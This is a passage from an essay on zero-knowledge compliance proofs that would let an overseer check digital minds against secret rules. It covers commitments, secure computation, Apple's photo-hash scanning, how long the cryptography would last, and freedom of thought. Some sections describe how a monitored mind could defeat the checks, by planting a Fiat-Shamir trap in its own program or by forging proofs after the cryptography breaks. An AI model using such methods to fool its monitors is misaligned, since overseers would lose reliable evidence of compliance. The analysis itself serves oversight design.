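2. Every proof refers to that same commitment, so anyone can confirm that the overseer used one rule for everyone.
3. A named body, such as a court, reads the predicate and signs the commitment. Anyone can then check that the approved rule is the one in use. Kroll and colleagues note that some American polling places have run updated voting software in place of the certified version, a switch that this step would expose.
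4. The overseer proves particular facts about the predicate without publishing it.
5. If someone challenges the rule later, a court can order the overseer to reveal it and compare it with the commitment.

For the fourth step, the equation from the toy listed-program rule works with the roles reversed. The program number, 10, is now public, and the forbidden numbers p and q are secret. The overseer proves that it knows a number u for which

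u(10 − p)(10 − q) = 1 (modulo 101).

If p = 3 and q = 5, then u = 26 works, as before. The public learns nothing about the list except that program 10 is not on it.

Using one rule for everyone doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the rule can include a clause that applies only to resident 5. The overseer would also have to prove that the rule never uses a person's identity. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar proof that someone's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed. Even then, a clause about people from a certain village could have much the same effect as one that names them.

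Proving that a rule contains no political category is harder. If each entry on a list has a label, the overseer can prove that none of the labels is "political", but it could have labelled a political pamphlet "explosives". The body that signs the list therefore has to read the entries. If the rule is a classifier, the overseer could prove that 10,000 published political essays all score below the limit, but the classifier could still have been trained to flag a slogan that appears in none of them.

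The fifth step fails if nobody asks for the rule. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar failure in American courts, where judges often seal surveillance orders temporarily and then forget them. The people under surveillance can't appeal against orders they don't know about, and the companies that hand over the data have little reason to appeal. In 2016, Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. An overseer could reduce this problem by publishing an opening date with each commitment and paying an independent advocate to challenge the rules.

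Frankle and colleagues propose that judges, police and companies post commitments to a public log and prove in zero knowledge that each request for data follows from a judge's order. The courts would also compute joint statistics, such as how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times, without revealing any individual case. Similar statistics on missing proofs could expose a misused rule, for example if the number missing under a weapons rule tripled in the month before an election.

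Frankle and colleagues point out that no log can force anyone to record what really happened. Police could still carry out surveillance that they never log. Digital people would have some protection, because a compliance proof requires their cooperation and they could refuse to prove anything about a rule that wasn't in the log.

Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, describe a way for the public to check that secret records comply with laws that are also secret. They quote Kafka on how painful it is "to be ruled by laws that one does not know". Their method is for auditing a government, whereas compliance proofs would audit a digital person under a secret law written by the overseer. The public could confirm that the overseer had applied its law consistently, but the person still couldn't read the law.

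### Who can make the proof?

To prove that a computation followed a rule, a prover normally needs to know the rule. *AgentProof*, a small demonstration by dvelton, hides an agent's policy from the verifier, but the program that makes the proof takes both the policy and the agent's log as input. If digital people made their own proofs this way, the rule would be hidden from others but known to the people who might want to evade it.

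In ERC-8354, the operator makes the proof, so the operator sees the action. This does little harm when the action is a payment on a public blockchain, because everyone will see it anyway. If a compliance proof worked the same way, the overseer would see the whole trace.

Secure multiparty computation avoids both problems by letting two parties calculate a result from their secret inputs without showing them to each other. Suppose one number in a person's state is 4 and the matching weight in the overseer's probe is 3. They want to multiply the two, working modulo 101. Beforehand, a trusted dealer gives the person the numbers 7 and 5 and gives the overseer 2 and 9, chosen at random except that 7 × 2 = 5 + 9. (Other protocols can replace the dealer.)

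- The person sends 4 − 7 = −3, and the overseer sends 3 − 2 = 1.
- The person calculates (1 × 7) + 5 + (−3 × 1) = 9.
- The overseer calculates (−3 × 2) + 9 = 3.

The two results add up to 12, which is 4 × 3. The messages reveal nothing because each side has subtracted a random number from its secret. The two sides do the same for every weight, add up their results, and jointly test whether the total is within the limit, revealing only the verdict. For a probe with 5,000 weights, at four bytes a number, the multiplications would require about 40 kilobytes of messages per state. A predicate that ran a whole language model would require far more data to be exchanged.

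The person must also prove that the trace they input is the one they committed to, and the overseer must prove the same about the weights. The overseer would also have to take part in every check, whereas a person can make an ordinary SNARK alone.

The greatest danger of joint computation is that the person no longer knows what question they are answering. Someone who makes their own proof can read the predicate and refuse if it concerns an informant. In a joint computation, they can't read it and have to rely entirely on the commitment, the approval and the proven facts about the rule.

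### Hidden lists of illegal images

People have already argued over a similar system, which Apple announced in August 2021. iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against a hidden list of known images of child sexual abuse. The list consisted of perceptual hashes, short codes designed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The check used private set intersection, which Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes as a way for two parties to find the items their secret sets share without revealing anything else about the sets.

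A simplified version of the method in Apple's own description works as follows, modulo 23. Apple has a secret number, 3, and its list contains an image with the hash 2. It puts 2³ = 8 on every phone. For each photo, the phone picks a random number, here 2. It sends Apple the photo's hash raised to that power and locks the photo's details with the key 8² = 18. Apple then raises the number it received to its own secret power:

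- If the photo's hash is 2, Apple receives 4 and calculates 4³ = 18, which opens the lock.
- If the photo's hash is 3, Apple receives 9 and calculates 9³ = 16, which doesn't.

The phone does the same thing whether or not a photo matches, so its owner can't learn what is on the list or whether a photo matched. The real protocol uses much larger numbers and adds more randomness, so Apple learns nothing about photos that don't match. Apple couldn't open any photo's details until about 30 photos had matched, after which a human reviewer would look at them.

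Critics mostly accepted the mathematics but objected to the list of hashes. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) points out that scanning by storage companies already relied on blind trust in the American child protection centre that supplies the hashes, and that mistakes or malice in making them could go unnoticed. Apple's plan would have extended that trust to a search on people's own phones. A government might also have pressed Apple to add political images to the list.

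Apple promised to include only hashes supplied by at least two organisations under different governments, and to publish a hash of the whole encrypted list so users could confirm that every phone had the same list. These measures resemble the first three steps above, but the public had no proof that the organisations had approved the entries. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022.

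Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three checks for such systems. Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, the operator can prove that a particular lawful image is not on it, and users eventually find out about false matches.

To allow the second check in the toy version, Apple could take a lawful picture with the hash 3, publish 3³ = 4 (modulo 23) and prove that it used the same secret power as for the list. Anyone can then see that the list on their phone contains 8 and not 4. A newspaper could ask for such a proof about its own photographs, but it would have to think of each one in advance. Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it.

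The European Union is still debating how far such scanning should go. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an interim regulation adopted in July 2026 lets companies scan messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028, but doesn't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Negotiators have provisionally left these messages out of the permanent law too, so that law probably wouldn't cover scanning on the device either.

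At least nine governments want the permanent law to let companies look for known images, new images, and adults grooming children. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, with prior approval. The next negotiating session is due on 8 December. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that important points remained open.

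The Parliament's version would be much easier to verify because outside groups can inspect a list of known images entry by entry. Detecting new images or grooming requires a classifier, and nobody can certify in the same way how it will classify new messages.

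## How long would the guarantees last?

Every practical proof system assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. Some of these problems are centuries old, but cryptographers have relied on them only since the 1970s. A digital person might live for centuries. The overseer would almost certainly have to replace the proof system in that time, probably more than once, and somebody could still hold copies of the old proofs.

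### What each kind of proof assumes

Elliptic-curve systems such as Nova assume that discrete logarithms are hard to find. Modulo 23, for example, 2^8 = 3, and the problem is to find the exponent 8 given 2 and 3. Trial and error works with numbers this small, but the standard attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could find discrete logarithms quickly.

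| Family | What must be hard | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | Finding discrete logarithms | Breaks soundness |
| Pairings (a special operation on some curves, which allows very short proofs) | Finding discrete logarithms and related problems | Breaks soundness |
| Lattices | Finding short distances in grids with many dimensions | No practical attack known |
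| Hash functions | Finding two inputs with the same output | Speeds up guessing |

The resources needed for Shor's attack keep falling. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) examines a circuit that performs one addition on Bitcoin's elliptic curve with 893 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The full attack repeats that addition many times, and each of the 893 qubits would need many physical qubits to correct its errors.

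Hash-based systems such as Sable have no comparable weakness, but they need a wider security margin against quantum search. Each attempt to forge a Sable proof has about a 1 in 2^103 chance of success. Quantum search could in theory find a successful attempt in about 2^52 steps, although each step would be far slower than an ordinary hash. Many non-interactive proofs from the other families also depend on a hash function, because they use the Fiat-Shamir method to choose the challenges.

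### Forged histories and exposed thoughts

If soundness breaks, someone who broke the rules can forge a proof of compliance for any day, past or future. Old proofs without a reliable date therefore become worthless, even the honest ones. Switching to a new proof system stops the forgeries but doesn't restore the old evidence.

If a proof's secrecy breaks, anyone who kept a copy can extract information about the thoughts behind it. No new system can protect copies that others already hold. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) discusses the same danger for encrypted messages, which adversaries are already collecting, hoping to read them later.

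The size of a proof limits how much it could reveal. An 8.5-kilobyte Nova proof can't contain a whole day's memories, but a person who made one every minute would publish about 4.5 gigabytes a year. Even a short proof could let an attacker confirm guesses, such as whether the person had read a particular letter.

### Why a commitment can't guarantee both

No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. A perfectly hiding commitment gives no information about its contents, even to someone with unlimited computing power. If the commitment is perfectly binding, even someone with that much power can't open it in two different ways.

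To see why, suppose a person commits to trace A and publishes the result, c. If the commitment is perfectly hiding, c is exactly as likely to come from some other trace B, so some random number must also turn B into c. With unlimited computing power, the person can try every random number until they find that one and then open c as B, which means the commitment isn't perfectly binding.

The commitments commonly used with Nova are perfectly hiding. In a toy version modulo 23, a person commits to a number m by picking a random number r, with both between 0 and 10, and publishing 2^m × 3^r. If m = 4 and r = 2, the result is 16 × 9 = 144, which is 6 modulo 23. But m = 7 and r = 3 also give 6, and so does every other m with the right r, so the 6 reveals nothing about m. To find another pair that gives 6, the person needs to know that 3 = 2^8. In the full-sized version, finding that exponent means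 solving a discrete logarithm.

Suppose the person also publishes 2^r, which is 4. Only r = 2 fits, and then only m = 4 fits, so the commitment is perfectly binding. However, anyone who can find discrete logarithms can work out r from 2^r and then read m. With the same quantum computer, someone could change the value in the first commitment or read the value in the second.

A related theorem from the late 1980s covers whole proofs. If every statement in NP had a proof with both soundness and secrecy against unlimited computing power, there would be short interactive proofs that a puzzle has no solution, for every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse. This hierarchy is a series of classes of problems, built by alternating "there exists" with "for every", and most researchers believe that each level is harder than the one below.

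Some statements are exempt from this limit, such as the claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, which can be proved with both soundness and secrecy unconditional. But an overseer needs a method that works for any predicate it might write, so it has to choose which guarantee is unconditional. The general proofs by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson have unconditional soundness and rely on encryption for secrecy. Other systems have unconditional secrecy and rely on computational assumptions for soundness.

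### Which guarantee should be unconditional?

Soundness has to hold only until the overseer has checked a proof and recorded its date, but secrecy has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy and the person could be harmed by what it reveals. Someone who lives for 300 years could still be alive when strangers read their early thoughts. The case for making soundness unconditional anyway is that a forged proof could hide a weapon that kills thousands.

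Unconditional soundness would also make short proofs impossible, though unconditional secrecy would not. A commitment shorter than the trace can't be perfectly binding, because many traces must share it. A perfectly binding commitment to one of Sable's longer traces would be about as large as the trace, or 2.4 terabytes.

A regime meant to last for centuries should make secrecy unconditional and keep updating the assumptions behind soundness. The overseer would bear most of the risk, because if someone secretly found a way to forge proofs, the overseer might accept forgeries for years.

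Unconditional secrecy also requires random numbers that nobody could predict even with unlimited computing power. Computers usually stretch a short random seed into a long sequence, and an attacker with enough computing power could recover the seed. A digital person would therefore need physical sources of randomness for their proofs. Other stored data, such as an encrypted archive of old traces, would still be at risk.

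### Failures in proof methods

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found an attack on the Fiat-Shamir method as applied to a popular kind of proof system. Earlier examples had used protocols designed to fail. In the new attack, the program being proved contains the hash function that chooses the challenge, so it can compute the challenge while it runs and prepare a false result that passes it. The researchers could also take any program, build another that behaves identically, and prove that the new one had produced any output they liked.

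The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the situations it covers are still "highly contrived". But a digital person who wrote their own program might be able to create such a situation by hiding a trap in it, since the compliance claim keeps the program secret behind a commitment. The overseer would want either a trusted party to review the program first or a proof system in which the program can't calculate its own challenge.

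Hash-based systems had a different setback in November 2025, when several groups, including Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart, disproved the strongest versions of conjectures that many designers had relied on. The conjectures concern Reed-Solomon codes, the polynomial encoding behind the lists these systems commit to. The systems open random positions in a committed list to test whether it nearly fits a low-degree polynomial, and the number of openings needed depends on how often each one exposes a bad list. The conjectures gave better detection rates than anyone had proved.

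Sable uses only proven rates, at which each opening adds about 0.48 bits of security, so its 153 openings give 73 bits. A forger must also solve a puzzle that takes about 2^30 hashes before each attempt, which raises the total to 103 bits. Under the strongest conjecture, each opening would have added a full bit, so 74 openings would have been enough to reach the same total. A system built that way would now have only about 65 bits of proven security. Its real security could be much higher, since disproving the conjecture doesn't provide an attack.

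Even Sable's security argument has one step that no published theorem covers. For that step, which concerns how Sable handles lists of different lengths, Solberg combines several known results and leaves a wide margin.

A design can also fail even if the hard problem behind it stays hard. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptography, and eight constructions failed. One was a lattice-based commitment that opens to every possible message. Its user could commit to one trace and later produce any other, without solving a lattice problem. Another was a voting system in which voters under pressure could no longer hide how they had voted.

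### Attacks on the hard problems themselves

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature method. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. The attack doesn't break lattice-based proofs, and no production system used HAWK, but a compliance regime would need signatures for expert judgments, consent letters and the proofs themselves. The same work improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for stored data, but doesn't affect the full version.

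An overseer would have to decide quickly whether a reported attack was real. Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Claims of a modest speed-up are much harder to check. Even with a machine-checked proof, experts have to confirm that the theorem describes the right thing.

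Anthropic's next lattice result, from November 2026, was a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes cryptography faster. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers, the algorithm's running time for lattices of fixed rank grows roughly as n^(log n), where n measures the size of each structured component. That is far slower growth than 2^n, but at the sizes in use, the attack would still need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

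Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use the current lattice standards to do nothing for now. Designers of lattice-based folding schemes have more reason to worry, since many of those schemes also use structured lattices and someone may improve the attack. Unstructured lattices would be a safer basis for proofs meant to last, but they require more computation. Anthropic found no better attacks on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind them.

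The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is less threatening than it sounds. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying many small conditions at once, takes exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved it, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation from a month later. This matters for proofs because a forger's task can be written as a puzzle of this kind, with the verifier's checks as the conditions.

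The new algorithms save too little to help a forger at realistic sizes. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a paper written largely by ChatGPT, derives an attack on one kind of lattice problem. The attack takes about 2^(N/√log N) steps, apart from an unknown constant in the exponent, where N is the size of the problem when written as a puzzle. For a 256-bit secret and moderate noise, N could be 2,560. If the constant were 1, the attack would then take about 2^760 steps, while guessing the secret would take at most 2^256. Researchers in Bochum have posted a similar algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms (kjfriedo, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*).

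The most serious warning came on December 5, 2026, in a joint statement from Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI. Each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, so both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

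Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had called for an immediate move to the same standards. Valsorda, a cryptographer, infers from this advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", but the agency hasn't confirmed this. Le Fil IA's *Filippo Valsorda déduit de l'avis de la NSA que les courbes elliptiques* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that the agency also wants organisations to identify early where they use pairings.

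If Valsorda is right, someone with an ordinary computer may be able to forge proofs in many elliptic-curve systems, including common versions of Nova. The Ethereum Foundation has given a similar warning about privacy applications. Old proofs with perfect secrecy would still hide their contents, because solving discrete logarithms doesn't help anyone read a perfectly hiding commitment. The new government standards wouldn't provide a replacement, since they cover encryption keys and signatures but not zero-knowledge proofs.

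Hash functions could remain secure even if other cryptography fails. Willison (2026) quotes Green's remark that, unless we live in "Minicrypt", this is an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing new ones anyway. Minicrypt is a hypothetical world in which one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist but public-key encryption is impossible. Proofs built only from hash functions could still work there, which is a good reason to prefer them in a long-lived regime.

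### Remedies and what they require

Proven bounds are the protection with the least overhead. For a system like Sable, they roughly double the number of openings, which makes the proof larger and slower to check but adds little to the person's work. They protect only against false conjectures about the encoding, not against a failure of the hash function.

The overseer could also require two proofs from unrelated systems, perhaps one based on hash functions and one on lattices, so that a forger would have to break both. If each proof took 80 times as much computation as running the mind, adding the second would slow the person from 1/81 of their speed without proofs to 1/161. CIRG recommends similar hybrids for encryption and signatures, along with designs that let people replace one scheme quickly.

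Using two proofs weakens secrecy, because a snoop needs to break only one of them. A person could force the snoop to break both systems by splitting their data. To hide the number 4, they could add a random 3, commit to the total of 7 in one system, and commit to the 3 in the other. But a liar who breaks only the second system can then change the 3 to a 5, which makes the hidden number 2. If both proofs have unconditional secrecy, the person can use two without adding any risk to secrecy.

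An old proof would still be good evidence after forgery became possible if a reliable date showed that it was made earlier. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed time-stamping documents by linking their hashes in a chain, so that nobody could insert a false entry later. An overseer could add each proof's hash to such a chain and publish the latest link in newspapers. This would burden the person very little, but someone would have to re-stamp the records with a newer hash function before the old one became insecure.

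It can be hard to know whether a proof is old enough to predate the discovery of a weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they found had always existed, and they are withholding exactly when they found them. Someone else may have found the same weaknesses earlier. If the affected systems included compliance proofs, a court couldn't tell whether a proof from 2024 could be trusted.

Re-proving old traces in a new system would remove that doubt, provided the original commitments were still binding. But the person would have to keep every trace, or save their inputs and run their mind through the same years again, perhaps consciously. The earlier estimate, based on 270 H100s, was $5.9 million for each year of thought at human speed, so re-proving a decade would cost $59 million. Finishing within a year would take 2,700 H100s on top of those needed for the person's current thinking.

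Another option, which takes less computation, is to prove in the new system that a valid old proof exists. For a mind with an IVC chain, in which each proof confirms that all earlier ones are valid, only the latest proof has to be checked. The new proof must be made before the old system is broken, because after that a forged proof would pass the same check. It provides no more evidence about the past than a time-stamped copy of the old proof, but it lets the chain continue.

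Deleting old proofs limits the damage if their secrecy fails. The overseer could check each proof, sign a dated receipt and keep only a hash of the proof. Deletion helps only if every copy is gone, which the person can't confirm. Public blockchains are designed never to delete anything, so compliance proofs shouldn't go on one unless their secrecy is unconditional. The person could keep their own copy as evidence for a later dispute, but they would have to guard it for the rest of their life.

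## Does proving compliance respect freedom of thought?

The case that compliance proofs respect freedom of thought rests on how little they reveal:

1. Policing thought is wrong because it exposes what people think.
2. A zero-knowledge proof exposes only the fact that the person complied.
3. Therefore, requiring such proofs does not commit that wrong.

The first premise is plausible because governments have usually had to find out what people thought before punishing them for it. A University of Oxford talk on mental privacy quotes the historian John Bagnall Bury, who began a book on free thought with the saying that people can think whatever they choose as long as they conceal it. Concealing their thoughts used to protect people from punishment. Compliance proofs could remove that protection, because an overseer could penalise a digital person for failing to prove obedience without learning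 what they had thought.

### What the right protects

Freedom of thought is a human right under Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty adopted in 1966. States may limit how people act on their beliefs, for example to protect public safety, but they may not interfere with thought itself, even in an emergency. Courts have rarely applied the right, so its content is unsettled. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, written as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that it has four parts:

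- Nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts.
- Nobody may punish people for their thoughts.
- Nobody may alter people's thoughts by coercion, manipulation or direct interference with the brain.
- States should create conditions in which people can think freely.

*The Autonomous Mind* (McCarthy-Jones, 2019) covers the first three and concludes that the right's purpose is mental autonomy. The political theorist Lucas Swaine argues that freedom of thought should count as a basic liberty in its own right. The Nathanson Centre's *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human*, a report on a lecture by the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, describes the right as protecting the process of thinking itself. If the right exists to protect autonomous thinking, secrecy is only one way to protect it.

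According to Shaheed, 21 countries still had laws against abandoning a religion in 2020, and 12 of them allowed the death penalty. Suppose one of these countries required a daily zero-knowledge proof that a digital person had not doubted the official religion. The proofs would reveal nothing else about believers, and doubters would go to prison without anyone learning what they had doubted or why. The law would destroy freedom of thought while exposing very little, so exposure can't be the only thing wrong with policing thought, and the first premise is false.

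### Punishment and self-censorship

A zero-knowledge proof helps keep thoughts private, which is the first part of the right, but does nothing to prevent punishment for them. Shaheed says that states must never punish people for beliefs, desires, fantasies or intentions they haven't acted on. Punishing someone for a thought that the authorities wrongly attributed to them can also violate the right. An overseer would do this if it penalised a vaccine researcher because a classifier mistook their work for weapon design.

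Penalties milder than prison can also be coercive. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, has objected to restrictions on education, medical care, employment and participation in public life when states use them to influence belief. An overseer whose only penalty was barring people without proofs from work would still put heavy pressure on their thinking.

Shaheed also describes evidence that people behave differently when they know someone is watching. Some researchers suggest that thorough digital surveillance affects what people read, whom they associate with and eventually what they think. Zero-knowledge proofs would relieve part of this pressure, since a digital person could read an embarrassing novel or consider leaving their spouse without the overseer finding out. But they would still have reason to avoid any subject close to a forbidden one, and if the rule was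 secret, they would have to guess which subjects those were.

A proof requirement might even alter a person's thinking directly, by forcing them to convert their mind to whole-number arithmetic. Shaheed lists direct changes to brain function as a possible violation of freedom of thought when the person hasn't freely agreed to them. Converting a digital person's mind would be such a change, and it would affect all their thoughts, including those no rule covers.

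### Steering beliefs without breaking a duty

An overseer can also influence a belief that it has promised to leave alone. Pasetto, Benzmüller and Markovich (2026), in *Formalizing Mental Privacy in LogiKEy*, used formal logic to show how. Their Logic for Mental Privacy expresses freedom of thought as duties that other parties owe to the thinker. If a is a person, c is a company and r is a protected statement, one of these duties is

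O(c→a) ¬E(c) ¬◇B(a) r.

Here B(a) r means that a believes r, and ◇ means "it is possible that". E(c) means that c brings something about, O(c→a) means that c owes a duty to a, and ¬ means "not". The formula means that c must not make it impossible for a to believe r. Similar duties protect disbelieving r and suspending judgment about it. Mental privacy is a separate right, under which a must be able to stop others from knowing what a believes.

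In the example, Alice uses an immersive platform called Cerebra, which infers her beliefs partly from brain signals. She believes this year is warmer than last year. She also believes that if this year is warmer and last year was too cold, climate change is acceptable. She has no opinion on whether last year was too cold.

Cerebra must not force Alice's opinion on whether climate change is acceptable, and it never does. Instead, it uses what it knows about her other beliefs to steer her into thinking that last year was too cold, and she then concludes on her own that climate change is acceptable.

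Pasetto and colleagues used automated reasoning tools to confirm that the story is logically consistent and that Cerebra violates Alice's mental privacy. A compliance checker that tested only for direct coercion about climate change would detect no violation. The result shows that the duties leave a gap, but not how easily anyone could exploit it, because the analysis assumes that Cerebra can steer Alice.

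Zero-knowledge proofs would make this method harder to use against a digital person, since Cerebra had to know Alice's beliefs to choose which one to change. But an overseer could do something similar to a whole population without reading anyone's mind. Suppose most people would oppose a new surveillance law if they learned how often officials had misused the old one. The overseer could promise never to make a rule about opinions of the law, and still forbid the programs people need to analyse the records of misuse. The proofs would cover only which programs people ran, and no rule would mention the opinion the overseer wanted to prevent.

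### Being made to certify innocence

The second premise is that a zero-knowledge proof exposes only compliance. Missing proofs and their timing can reveal more, but even if they didn't, a person may have a right to keep compliance itself private. Shaheed reports that in some places children can skip religious classes only if someone first affirms that they hold a different belief, for instance with a "certificate of atheism". The certificate discloses a single fact, the child's belief, which is what the child may have a right to keep private.

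Shaheed also suggests that freedom of thought includes a right to remain silent without explaining why. If the overseer treated every missing proof as a failed check, a digital person would lose that right and would face the same penalty for refusing on principle as for designing a weapon.

Courts have dealt with similar demands in cases about oaths. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a California rule that veterans had to declare they did not advocate overthrowing the government to get a tax exemption. The Court rejected the procedure because it made veterans prove their own innocence. Since officials can make mistakes, people who have to do this tend to avoid lawful speech that is close to what the law forbids. A perfect proof system would remove this problem because anyone innocent could always prove it, but the problem would return if the system used a classifier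 that sometimes misread innocent thoughts.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003) concerned a political prisoner who refused to renounce the communist beliefs that South Korea attributed to him. The government later replaced its "ideology conversion" system with an oath to obey the law. The committee found the oath still coercive because prisoners who cooperated were offered better treatment and a better chance of parole. This finding matters for compliance proofs because they also require people to certify only that they obey the rules.

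An oath is worse than a proof in that it makes people profess something, perhaps against their conscience, while a proof only establishes a fact about a computation. But a dissenter can swear an oath insincerely and go on thinking as before. McCarthy-Jones, in *The state can read your mind*, warns that punishing people for thinking in public produces "better liars, cowards and conformists". Lying would not work against a sound proof system, so people would have to avoid the forbidden thoughts or accept the penalty.

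Some compelled disclosure is clearly acceptable. In *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022) give the example of witnesses, who have to tell a court what they know about a crime. But witnesses answer questions about a particular event, while a digital person would have to account for every moment of their life, even if nobody suspected them of anything.

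### When a thought can harm someone else

The main reason to require proofs despite these objections is that a digital mind may be able to do serious harm without affecting anything outside itself. Ligthart (2025), in *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?*, quotes Bublitz's argument that thought can be broadly protected because unexpressed mental events "generally lack the potential to adversely affect others". Mind crime is a clear exception, because its victims are inside the mind that harms them.

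Bostrom and Shulman suggest another possible exception. An AI might violate someone's privacy merely by thinking, if it could build an accurate model of their inner life from their public behaviour. They argue that freedom of thought will need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may limit the free speech of billionaires.

Designing a weapon is a harder case because the design harms nobody until someone uses it, so forbidding it is closer to punishing preparation for a crime. Shaheed warns about how far such laws can reach, since some states already criminalise viewing online material that might help a terrorist. But a digital person could send a finished design around the world in seconds, so an overseer that waited for an outward act might be too late.

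Whether the possibility of catastrophe justifies an exception to freedom of thought depends partly on whether the right is absolute. Ligthart and colleagues consider three common ways to justify rights: their costs and benefits, what people would agree to in a hypothetical social contract, and widely shared moral intuitions. All three tend to support rights that allow exceptions in extreme cases. Some readings of Kant support absolute rights, but those readings also seem to forbid lying to save someone from a murderer, which most people find implausible.

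*Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025) proposes a few limits on parts of the right, as long as they leave its essence intact. According to Ligthart and colleagues, McCarthy-Jones can imagine a judge issuing a warrant to search someone's mind. But a judge would normally want evidence against that person first, and a general proof requirement applies to everyone, with or without such evidence. The overseer could reply that private computation gives no outward signs, so evidence would rarely appear in time. That reply has some force for a mind known to be able to design such a weapon, but much less for the many minds that could not.

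The answer also depends on which thoughts the right covers. Ligthart favours the view that the right mainly protects thoughts that greatly affect how someone lives, such as political, philosophical and scientific views. The European Court of Human Rights has similarly said that protected views must have a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". A preference for tea over coffee probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would a recipe for nerve gas, though a scientific theory behind the recipe might.

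Bublitz would protect a much wider range of thoughts, but the protection would be absolute only against serious interference. He would judge seriousness partly by how intrusive the method is. Zero-knowledge proofs make each check less intrusive, but checking every thought for a lifetime could still be a serious interference.

### Consent and licences

An overseer could avoid some of these objections by requiring proofs only from people who agree to provide them. For example, it could license a powerful chemistry simulator to anyone willing to prove that they followed the rules while using it. People who didn't want to prove anything could do without the simulator. This would be reasonable for an optional activity, as long as applicants understood what they were agreeing to.

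Consent means much less when people would lose something they need by refusing. Shaheed reports allegations that some religious organisations provided humanitarian aid only to people who converted. A digital person who needed a licence to work, or to run at all, would be in a similar position. Shaheed recommends asking whether consent was free and informed, and whether one side had much more power than the other, and an overseer that controls a digital person's access to computing power has about as much power over them as anyone could.

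Even voluntary proofs put pressure on people who refuse, because each innocent person who volunteers makes the others look more suspicious. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 people have broken a rule, so a randomly chosen person has a 1% chance of being guilty. If 900 innocent people volunteer proofs, 10 of the remaining 100 are guilty, and the chance for each of them rises to 10%. If 980 volunteer, it rises to 50%.

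Digital minds might also consent because someone designed them to. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent may not protect AIs if their makers engineer that consent, or if an unusually compliant AI copies itself many times to meet demand. If many copies of a mind were happy to make proofs, employers could easily conclude that anyone who refused had something to hide.

### A less intrusive option than inspection

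Compliance proofs are easiest to defend when the alternative is to read someone's mind. If a court has good reason to ask whether a person ran a particular program, a proof can settle the question without exposing their memories. The person would usually have reason to prefer this to an inspector with full access, even if the inspector promised to forget everything afterwards. An overseer that is entitled to check should accept a proof whenever one would be enough.

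The comparison doesn't show that the overseer is entitled to check. Ligthart and colleagues set out seven conditions that Bublitz has proposed for overriding freedom of thought. One is that no less invasive method is available, which a zero-knowledge proof might well meet. But the person must also be unable to decide for themselves, and the intervention must aim to improve their ability to think and be in their best medical interest. A proof requirement meant to prevent crime fails these conditions. Bublitz wrote them with psychiatric treatment in mind, so an exception for public safety would need its own justification.

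Less intrusive checks are also easier to add. Inspections take time and provoke opposition, which limits how many rules an overseer can enforce. With proofs, the person being checked does most of the work, and a new rule may add very little to it. For a mind that worked like a large language model, a thousand new rules that each used a linear probe would increase the computation to be proved by less than 0.02%.

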